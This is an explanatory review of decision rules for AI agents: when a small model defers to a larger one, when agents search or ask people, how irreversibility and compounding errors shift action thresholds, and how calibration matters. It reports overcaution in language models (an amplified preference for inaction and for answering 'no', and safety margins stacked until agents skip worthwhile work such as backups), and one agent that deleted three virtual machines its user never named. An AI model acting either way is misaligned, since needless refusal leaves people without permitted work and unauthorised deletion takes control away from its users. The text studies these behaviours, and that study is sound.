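Wald's boundaries stay fixed because his observer can always draw again, but an agent answering a question eventually reaches the end of its answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analyses a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one while it is still writing. At each step, the small model estimates the probability b that its finished answer would be correct, using signals such as how evenly its predictions are spread over possible next words. How much each signal should change b must be learned from earlier attempts with known results.

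The simplest rule compares deferring now with finishing the answer. It uses these quantities:

- q is the probability that the larger model answers correctly.
- γ is the one-off cost of deferring, including the delay.
- L is the loss from a wrong final answer.
- T is the number of steps in a complete answer, and t is the number taken so far.
- κ is the cost of each further step by the small model.

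Deferring has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Deferring is therefore better when b is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step, the threshold is q − γ/L. If the larger model never errs, q is 1 and the threshold is the same as Chow's 1 − c/H. The threshold is higher earlier in the answer because deferring then also saves the remaining steps.

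This rule ignores the possibility of writing a little more and deferring later. Shaikh allows for it with a dynamic program, a calculation that starts at the last step and works backwards. Let V(t, b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards:

V(T, b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L }

V(t, b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V(t + 1, b′)] } for t < T

At each step the agent compares deferring with paying for one more step and then choosing well.

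Shaikh proves that the best policy has a single threshold at each step. The proof works backward from the last step, where a higher b means a lower expected cost. A higher b at one step makes higher values of b more likely at the next, so if expected cost falls with b at one step, it also falls with b at the step before, and so on back to the first step. The cost of deferring is the same for every b, while the expected cost of continuing falls as b rises. The two costs therefore cross at most once, so deferring is best below some value of b and continuing is best above it.

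That value can rise or fall as the answer proceeds. The cost of the remaining steps is a reason to defer early, and the chance to learn more is a reason to wait. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer has 40 steps, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15 and L is 1. With κ = 0.002, the best threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when there is nothing more to learn. With κ ten times higher, the threshold is about 1 for the first 20 steps, so the agent should defer at once. The threshold then falls to 0.20 near step 37 before rising again.

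The simple rule did badly with the lower κ. Its first threshold was 0.828 and the small model started at b = 0.6, so the rule deferred 62% of questions at the first step. It ended with 93.4% of answers correct, compared with 96.0% for the dynamic program, which also used less computation. A constant threshold tuned to the task reached 95.8% with the same amount of computation as the dynamic program. Most of the dynamic program's improvement over the simple rule therefore came from not deferring too early, and letting the threshold change added little.

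Shaikh then tried the idea on 257 short programming problems with two versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. The smaller version solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. Shaikh had published three predictions beforehand and reports that the test confirmed two:

- Deferring midway would give better accuracy for the same cost than other ways of choosing between the models. To reach about 75% accuracy, it used 30% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) than letting the small model finish every answer before deciding. It deferred 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through.
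- The small model's b would become better at separating good attempts from bad ones as it wrote. The chance that a successful attempt had a higher b than a failed one rose from 0.51 to 0.76, almost steadily.

The remaining prediction, that the advantage would shrink as the probabilities became less accurate, was not tested. The test also didn't include a system that chooses a model before any writing begins, although the prediction about computation covered such systems. Counting tokens makes the result look better than it is, because a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation as one from the smaller model. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence about the dynamic program.

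The test does support accumulating evidence over the whole attempt. Between about a quarter and halfway through, signals from failed attempts briefly looked as good as those from successful ones. This would have misled an agent that reacted only to its latest signal, whereas b only stopped improving for a while.

### Search, ask, or keep working

An agent that lacks a fact can often do other work in the meantime. Wang and colleagues model several agents that can question the same person. In each period, an agent can search old records for its missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If a search finds the fact first, the agent withdraws the question.

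Failed searches make further searching less attractive. Let r be the chance that the answer is on file and α the chance that one search finds it if it is. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

αr(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ].

With r = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

| Failed searches | Chance the answer is on file | Chance the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
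| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for an agent with no other work left has two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. One determines when the agent sends its question to a person, and the other when it stops searching while the question is waiting. In their example, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the person's effort in answering, and the person is free half the time. Once the agent has asked, a successful search spares the person the effort of answering and avoids an average wait of two periods, which together are worth 3. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.1/3, or about 0.033. After five failures the chance is no longer that high, so the agent should stop searching.

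When the agent should ask depends on how much the question interrupts the person. If the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should search once before asking if the penalty is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because a successful search can prevent the interruption only if it comes before the question.

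An agent that has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose the answer is on file with probability 0.5, one search shows whether it is, and interrupting the person carries a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. The same agent with one period of work left should ask immediately. If the person is free, the agent can do that work while it gets its answer, whereas searching first would delay the work. Asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

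The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. For the agent with work left, it lowers the total expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person again answers more often. A developer who judged agents by how rarely they asked would therefore sometimes prefer the worse policy.

When several questions are waiting, the person must choose which to answer first. Wang and colleagues show that no score computed from each question's own task always gives the best order. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably on file, task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not on file, and task C's answer is certainly not on file. With only A and B waiting, answering A first is slightly better (6.100 against 6.135, where lower is better). Once C joins them, answering B first is better (7.360 against 7.650), because A's agent will probably find its own answer while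 the person deals with B, leaving the person free for C. Tasks A and B haven't changed, so any score computed from each task alone would rank them the same way in both cases.

Their own policy calculates the cost of each task separately, then adds the delay that each pair of tasks would cause by sharing the person. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules: always asking about the most urgent task, asking in random order, and searching once before asking. Most of that reduction came from better decisions about each task, since a policy that handled every task well but ignored the sharing had a cost only about 1% higher. Sharing mattered more with more agents, and the advantage over that policy reached 12% with 48 tasks.

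A trial with agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol gave similar results. When the person was rarely free and searching was costly, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with ignoring the sharing, though ten sets of tasks per setting are too few to measure this precisely. The agents carried out every step correctly, so the trial compared only when they searched and asked questions. In the model, people's answers and successful searches are also always right.

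### Actions that close off later choices

Unlike the agents in Wang and colleagues' model, real agents can act on a guess, and the harm from a wrong guess depends heavily on whether they can undo the action. Lin and colleagues compare two agents that are equally likely to fail. One may open the wrong file, which is easy to correct, while the other may email the wrong person.

Suppose the folder is disposable with probability 0.96 and the agent has no way to check today. Deleting it now is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = +0.20, which is better than never deleting it. But suppose the developer will be back tomorrow and will know whether she needs it. If the agent waits, it can ask her and delete the folder only if she doesn't need it, which is worth 0.96 minus the loss from a day's delay. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.76.

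Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made this argument about decisions such as whether to develop wild land. People can develop a valley later if they learn that it has little value as wilderness, but once they develop it, they can't restore it if they learn the opposite. Preserving the valley has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, because only preservation lets them use what they learn. For the folder this value is 0.76. It would be zero if the agent could restore the deleted folder tomorrow at no loss, because the developer's answer would then be as useful after deletion as before.

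Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for firms, which is to make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Under this rule, it is sometimes better to act immediately. Suppose that keeping the folder overnight creates a 10% chance that the disk fills up and destroys a long computation worth 20. Waiting then has an expected loss of 2, more than the 0.76 it gains, so the agent should delete the folder now if it has no other way to free space. Waiting until morning to find out whether the backup failed is also risky, because the developer's work could be lost if the disk dies overnight. In environmental policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible, because money spent on controlling pollution may be impossible to recover, and so may an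 ecosystem damaged while people wait to learn more.

Agents can often avoid the conflict by choosing a reversible version of the action. Suppose the agent moves the folder to a Trash folder on another disk, which frees the space as deletion would. If the developer wants the folder, she has to notice that it is missing and move it back, so H falls from 19 to 1. The action threshold falls from 0.95 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. At p = 0.9, moving the folder is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than running the rebuild before a permanent deletion (0.665) or deferring to the developer at c = 0.2 (0.7).

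A Trash folder on the same disk frees no space until someone empties it, so B would be close to zero until then. If the Trash empties itself after 30 days, H depends on whether the developer notices in time. With a one-in-ten chance that she doesn't, H is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.8, and the threshold is 0.74.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without an error only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it can make an error on no more than about one step in 2,000.

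The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues point out that multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance of completing a task only if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Each step's average accuracy is much less informative. If each of 100 steps is right in 99% of runs, the errors might all occur in the same 1% of runs, leaving the rest perfect, or every run might contain exactly one error. When they tested two models in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, errors tended to occur together, and multiplying the average accuracies underestimated the agents' reliability. The evidence from chains of questions was weaker, with a small correlation between errors in only one of four conditions.

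Multiplying per-step success rates also assumes that an agent can't repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, 99% accuracy per step leaves one lasting error per 1,000 steps, and about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed. Reversible actions therefore help by reducing the harm of each error and leaving time to find it.

A long task doesn't by itself justify a higher threshold for every action. If an agent deletes 30 unrelated folders, each with p = 0.96, the chance that it makes no mistake is only 29%, but each deletion is still worth +0.20 and all 30 together are worth +6. If the developer would find even one wrong deletion intolerable, then 19 was too low a value for H. But when later steps depend on earlier ones, an unnoticed error at step 5 of 100 can waste the next 95 steps, while the same error at step 95 can waste only five. H is then larger near the beginning, and so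 is the action threshold.

Shared assumptions also make early checks more valuable. At p = 0.993, the rebuild isn't worth running for a single folder, because it improves the decision by only 0.027, less than the 0.05 penalty for running it. But suppose one tool created 30 such folders, so that either all of them are disposable or none are, and one rebuild tests them all. The improvement is then about 0.81 for the same penalty, so the agent should run the rebuild before deleting the first folder.

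## Doing nothing: justified caution or bias

The formulas so far compare every option with leaving things alone, which is worth 0, but this baseline gives inaction no advantage. Suppose an automatic clean-up job will delete the folder at midnight unless the agent cancels it. The action is now cancelling. It spares the developer a loss of 19 if the folder isn't disposable and forgoes a gain of 1 if it is, so B = 19, H = 1 and the action threshold is 0.05. The agent should cancel the job if there is more than a 5% chance that the folder isn't disposable. That is the same as keeping the folder whenever p is below 0.95, so the best outcome doesn't depend on which option we call inaction.

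If an agent has no way to check and still keeps the folder at p = 0.97, it needs a reason not already included in B, H and p. People often favour the default without such a reason.

### Two biases that can point in opposite directions

Status-quo bias is a preference for the existing state because it already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment, published by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser in 1988, in which people imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. An investment became much more popular when the instructions said that much of the money was already in it, even though switching would cost almost nothing. In another study, one group of Californians had reliable electricity and a second group had a cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred to keep their service and only 5.7% chose the second group's.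 In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs.

Omission bias is a preference for inaction itself. In 1991 Mark Spranca and colleagues studied it as a tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Either omission bias or status quo bias could explain the investment experiment, because keeping the existing portfolio also meant doing nothing. *CogBias* (2026) credits Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron with separating the two biases experimentally in 1992.

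The clean-up job also distinguishes status-quo bias from omission bias. An agent with status-quo bias cancels the job because the folder exists now, while one with omission bias lets the job delete it. Without the job, both agents keep the folder, so a developer who saw only that case couldn't tell which bias the agent had.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test to detect status-quo bias in debates about raising human intelligence. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, the test is whether they think changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If they do, they should explain why the present value is better than those on either side, since this can be true of only a few values.

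Suppose an agent manages a server that keeps its logs for 30 days. The developer proposes 40 days, and the agent declines because the logs would take up too much space. She then proposes 20, and it declines because engineers might need the older logs. Each reason is sensible alone, but together they imply that 30 is about right, which the agent hasn't shown. If it declines every change, it would have defended 20 or 40 days just as readily had that been the existing setting.

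Leaving the setting at 30 days can be justified. Someone may have chosen that number carefully, much as evolution may have tuned the size of the human heart, though this is weak evidence for keeping it if the server has changed a lot since. The disruption of switching may also outweigh the benefits, which Bostrom and Ord think could be true of the United States adopting the metric system.

They also propose a double reversal test. Say a new service writes so much that the logs will soon last only 20 days, and the agent adds disk space to keep them at 30. Later the developer retires the service, and the logs will last 40 days unless the agent removes the extra space. If removing it would be a mistake, there is a strong case that adding it would have been a good idea even before the new service arrived.

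An agent that always declines passes this second test, because it would refuse to add the space and later refuse to remove any without contradicting itself. To expose a preference for inaction, a tester has to present the same two outcomes twice and switch which one follows from doing nothing. Researchers have done this with language models, as described below.

### Reasons to favour the default

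An agent may be justified in doing nothing because it lacks the authority to act. Deleting a file often requires someone's consent, while leaving it alone rarely does, and raising the threshold for action doesn't replace that consent. An agent's authority can also require it to act. For example, a developer who puts an agent in charge of nightly backups hasn't authorised it to skip one.

Deleting the folder is permanent, while keeping it leaves the option of deleting it later. But the harm of 19 already accounts for that permanence, and inaction can be irreversible too.

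**Unknown side effects.** The present arrangement has worked so far, and deleting the folder might break a program that everyone has forgotten. This argument has some force for deletions because the freed space is rarely worth much more than expected, while the damage could be far worse than expected. If unknown side effects add 6 to the expected harm, H rises to 25 and the threshold to 0.962.

Bostrom and Ord object that unknown effects can also be good, so uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected bad surprises outweigh the good ones. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature or music. Similarly, an agent that declines a security update because it might break something should also consider the unknown attacks the update would prevent.

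### When any one agent can act

The remaining argument is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several agents all want the common good and each can carry out the same plan alone. Each estimates the plan's value with some error. If the plan is harmful, a single overestimate is enough to set it in motion, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

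In the model, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the plan's true value is −1, a lone agent will mistake it for a good plan about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

An agent can correct for the curse without contacting the others by estimating the plan's value on the assumption that its estimate is the highest. If true values are normally distributed around 0, also with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

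To apply this to the folder, suppose five agents share a disk and each runs its own check at p = 0.9. The checks are as accurate as the rebuild, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expected value, before subtracting anything for the checks, depends on who decides:

| Rule for deleting the folder | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Any agent whose check passes may delete it | 0.470 |
| One designated agent decides from its own check | 0.715 |
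| At least three of the five checks must pass | 0.890 |
| All five checks must pass | 0.531 |

An agent whose check passes would normally raise p to 0.994. But when any one of the five agents may delete the folder, this agent's decision matters only if the other four checks have failed. In that case, p is about 0.02.

Requiring all five checks to pass creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. Any one agent can block a deletion, so the most pessimistic agent decides, and the group keeps 41% of disposable folders. If every agent were more cautious, the group would keep even more of them.

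The remedies proposed in "The Unilateralist's Curse" include a majority vote and letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. The vote does best in the table, but after subtracting 0.05 for each check, the designated agent comes out slightly ahead, with 0.665 for its one check against 0.640 for the vote's five. The curse is weaker for copies of one model that see the same evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five checks always agreed, every rule would be worth 0.715 before the subtraction.

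Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance more easily than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse partly offset the discouragement.

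Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often correct for the curse already. If a researcher's software finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects, the researcher should still pass the drug on, because the later stages of development exist largely to find such problems. The same reasoning largely applies to an agent that submits a code change for review, but not to one that edits a live database. In Armstrong's view, extra caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expects future AI to involve all three.

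### Counting each reason once

Most of these reasons already have a place in the calculation:

| Reason for caution | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks authority | In neither p nor H; the action is unavailable until someone consents |
| Nobody can undo the action | In H, or in the value of waiting |
| The action may have unknown side effects | In H, as an expected loss |
| Other agents could take the same action | In p, estimated as if this agent's decision settles the matter |
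| The user would regret the loss | In H |

If a developer has already adjusted H or p for one of these considerations, raising the threshold for it as well counts it twice. Suppose she sets H at 19 because nobody could restore the folder, and then raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 because deletion is irreversible. A threshold of 0.99 is correct for H = 99, so the agent will treat the loss as more than five times as bad as she thinks it is. At p = 0.97, with no check available, it will keep the folder and forgo an expected gain of 0.40.

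Double counting is especially likely when different people add safety margins separately. If the people who train the model, those who write its instructions and those who design its safeguards each double the odds it needs before acting, a requirement of 19 to 1 becomes 152 to 1, and the probability threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.993.

Some people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are the same. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral constraints and apply their test only to judgements about consequences. A developer might hold this view, or might just be angrier about a file her agent deleted than about a job that failed because the disk was full. Her agent should respect that preference, and H can include it.

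When nobody has estimated H, "if in doubt, do nothing" is a crude substitute. It works tolerably for deletions but badly for backups, because an agent following it would ignore the garbled log line, even though rerunning the backup is worthwhile even if the first run probably succeeded. The resulting losses are easy to overlook because the agent's record of its actions includes wrong deletions but not backups it never ran.

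*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by its results in practice. By that standard, a preference for inaction could help an agent that is overconfident about deletions but hurt the same agent when it decides whether to make a backup.

### Language models in moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how language models and people respond to dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 2025). In the first study, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.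 The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas. A second study with 474 people and a third with 491, which used everyday dilemmas from the forum Reddit, found the same preference in the models.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with a roommate who has a serious problem. In one version, you are on an important call, so helping means leaving it. In the other, the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with her, so helping means staying. In questions about helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models did the same when helping required action, but they chose to help 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

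The models had a separate tendency to answer "no". A model might say it would not leave the meeting to help, and also say it would not stay in the meeting instead of helping. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

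Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models.

The lean towards "no" may have little to do with moral judgement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, varying the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which the word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no clear preference for rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning looked nearly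 unbiased in the ordinary comparison, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

### A larger test of omission bias

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 pairs of scenarios for *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to speaking up in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, which the researchers count as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias. One "yes" and one "no" are consistent because they lead to the same outcome in both versions.

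Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also had the highest rate of action bias, 22.7%, so it was less consistent than two models with more omission bias. In each of three model families, the larger model had less omission bias: 29.8% against 55.0% for Gemma, 11.0% against 49.1% for Llama, and 16.5% against 27.4% for Qwen. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about size, and the models may also differ in training. Among five additional models, the rates ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for GLM-4.6.

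These rates would be lower for more typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only scenarios in which at least two of them consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models' average rate was 30% on these scenarios and about 17% on a random sample of all 657 valid pairs.

The researchers then tried four prompts. The table shows averages for the eight models:

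| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Imagining the default reversed resembles the reversal test, but it nearly doubled the bias. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has given a tentative "no" then generates reasons to justify it.

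Even the two helpful prompts replaced some omission bias with action bias. For Llama 3.1 70B, thinking step by step lowered omission bias from 11.0% to 8.7% but raised action bias from 4.6% to 16.5%, so the model became less consistent overall. A developer who tracked only omission bias would have missed that change. Stating a principle first raised the smaller Llama's omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%.

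A serious weakness of the design is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. A model that merely leans towards the word "no" will therefore appear to have omission bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest such lean in Huang's tests, so some of its 17.9% omission-bias rate here may come from that lean.

The default can also be informative. In some pairs, the model has to decide whether to stop something that a colleague or a hospital committee has already started. Lee and colleagues excluded the decision-maker's superiors to avoid measuring obedience, but a model could still reasonably take a committee's choice of a plan as evidence that the plan is sound.

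### From dilemmas to agents with tools

These results are weak evidence of where an agent's action threshold lies. The models in OMIT had to answer yes or no to a story, with no probability and no option to check a fact or defer. The scenarios were also deliberately contentious. A model that rates two outcomes almost equally good loses little by using inaction as a tie-breaker, and it may not do so when one option is clearly better.

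Defaults influence agents that operate software. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), 3,600 agents built on six models shopped in a simulated grocery store, choosing one product from each of six categories. Preselecting a product made the agents more likely to buy it. More reasoning weakened this effect, mainly in each company's flagship model, but it made agents more responsive to cues about what other shoppers chose, mainly in the smaller models. Accepting a preselected product both keeps the existing state and requires no action, so the experiment can't distinguish status-quo bias from omission bias. The agent also buys something either way, so its choice is quite different from deciding whether to delete a folder.

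A model that prefers inaction in stories may still act rashly with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, deleted three virtual machines that its user had never named. The clean-up job would test for omission bias more directly. A researcher could give an agent the same evidence about a folder twice, once with an automatic deletion due at midnight and once without. The agent would have to know that the job runs regardless of the folder's contents, because a deletion that the developer had scheduled herself would suggest that she wanted the folder gone. If the agent let the job delete the folder but wouldn't delete it when no job was scheduled, that would be evidence of omission bias in an agent with tools.

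## How good the agent's probabilities must be

An agent compares its own probability estimate, p, with its thresholds. How accurate p must be depends on the decision, but the usual measures of accuracy don't account for it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reliability diagram shows calibration, the match between an agent's stated probabilities and how often it is right. To draw one, a researcher groups past cases by stated probability and plots how often the agent was right in each group. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and how often the agent was right, weighted by group size.

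Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases the agent gets right from cases it gets wrong. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise the score.

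Suppose 90 of 100 folders are disposable. One agent gives every folder a 0.9 probability of being disposable. Another gives each disposable folder a probability of 0.6 and each of the other 10 a probability of 0.4. Both can run the rebuild, with the same costs as before.

| Agent | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Value per folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates every folder at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.665 |
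| Rates disposable folders at 0.6, others at 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.765 |
| Rates disposable folders at 1, others at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated but has to check every folder because it can't tell them apart. The agent that uses 0.6 and 0.4 is badly calibrated and has the worst Brier score. It still makes better decisions, because it checks only the disposable folders and leaves the others alone. A developer who noticed the pattern could relabel its scores as 1 and 0 and get the results in the last row, but no relabelling would help the constant agent.

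### Why errors matter near a threshold

Deleting the folder at once is worth 20p − 19, and running the rebuild first is worth 1.85p − 1. An error in p loses something only if it moves the agent across a threshold:

| Agent's estimate | Probability the evidence supports | What the agent does | Loss compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.95 | Deletes at once | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | Checks first | 0.06 |
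| 0.60 | 0.95 | Checks first | 0 |

The largest error in the table, 35 points, does no harm because the agent would have checked anyway, and passing the check still raises its estimate from 0.60 to 0.96, which is high enough for it to delete.

For the folder, overestimating the probability that it is disposable is the more dangerous error. A needless check loses at most 0.15, made up of 0.05 for running it and 0.1 because one disposable folder in ten fails it. Skipping a needed check loses 0.18 for every percentage point by which the true probability falls below 0.992. For the backup, underestimating the probability of failure is the more dangerous error. An agent that puts the chance of a failed backup at 3% when it is really 20% doesn't rerun it and loses an expected 3.0, while a needless rerun never loses more than 1.

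An agent with a low ECE can therefore still make bad decisions. Suppose an agent estimates a probability of 0.995 for half its folders, where the true probability is 0.95. For the other half, it estimates 0.95 where the true probability is 0.995. Researchers often compute ECE with ten groups of equal width, which puts both estimates in the group from 0.9 to 1. The errors cancel and the ECE is zero, but the agent loses an average of 0.41 per folder. An agent that estimates 0.6 whenever the true probability is 0.9 has an ECE of 0.30 but loses nothing.

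Measuring accuracy separately on each side of a threshold would be better, but doing so takes a lot of data when the threshold is close to 1. To be 95% sure that folders rated above 0.992 are disposable at least that often, a developer would need to check about 360 of them without finding a mistake.

### Two results on the cost of wrong probabilities

An agent that overestimates every probability by μ behaves as if its threshold were μ lower. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if the agent can only act or escalate, and the best threshold is τ = 1 − c/H, its expected loss grows as μ moves away from zero in either direction.

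Their proof also gives the size of the loss. At a true probability p slightly below τ, acting is worse than escalating by (τ − p)H, which is close to zero near the threshold. If cases are spread evenly there with density f, a small bias μ causes a total loss of about fHμ²/2, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss. The bias can't stay constant near 1, because overstating 0.97 by 5 points would give a probability above 1.

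Shaikh, whose small model decides while writing whether to hand over to a larger one, gives a bound for errors of any shape. Let b be the best estimate that the model's signals allow and b̂ the estimate it uses. If the model defers below the point where deferring and finishing the answer have equal expected costs, then

excess cost ≤ L × average of |b − b̂|,

where L is the loss from a wrong answer. The two estimates lead to different choices only when the threshold lies between them. The harm from the wrong choice is then L times the distance from b to the threshold, which can't be more than L times the distance from b to b̂.

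The bound fails at other thresholds. In Shaikh's counterexample, the two options are equally good at 0.75, but the agent switches between them at 0.5. With b = 0.49 and b̂ = 0.51, the excess loss is 0.26, but the formula would allow only 0.02. Most of the excess loss comes from the badly placed threshold.

Because b can't be observed, Shaikh also derives a bound that uses measurable quantities. The excess loss is at most L times the square root of the difference between the agent's Brier score and the best score its signals allow. ECE doesn't provide such a bound, because a small ECE doesn't rule out a problem, even though a large one proves there is one.

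Shaikh concludes that developers should improve calibration before refining the decision rule, and calls "confidently wrong" cases the main way this kind of deferral fails. The simulation supports putting calibration first less strongly than it appears to. When Shaikh gave 30% of the wrong answers the same signals as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. But 60% of all answers in the simulation were right, so an answer that looked right still had an 83% chance of being right, which is high enough to keep the answer at Shaikh's costs. The mistakes came from poor discrimination. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have made them, because its signals couldn't separate these wrong answers from right ones.

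### How accurate agents' stated confidence is

Two studies from 2026 tested the simplest way to get p, which is to ask the model for a number. Both used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared this forecast with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The tasks were 300 HotpotQA questions, which require searching several documents, and the household game ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps.

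| Model and task | Tasks completed | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted failure much better than the agent's own forecast did. Llama tended to be more confident in the attempts that failed than in those that succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested only on HotpotQA, answered 72% of the questions correctly, and its confidence ranked cases better than the step count did. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.248, about twice Qwen's on the same questions, even though Gemini is the more capable model.

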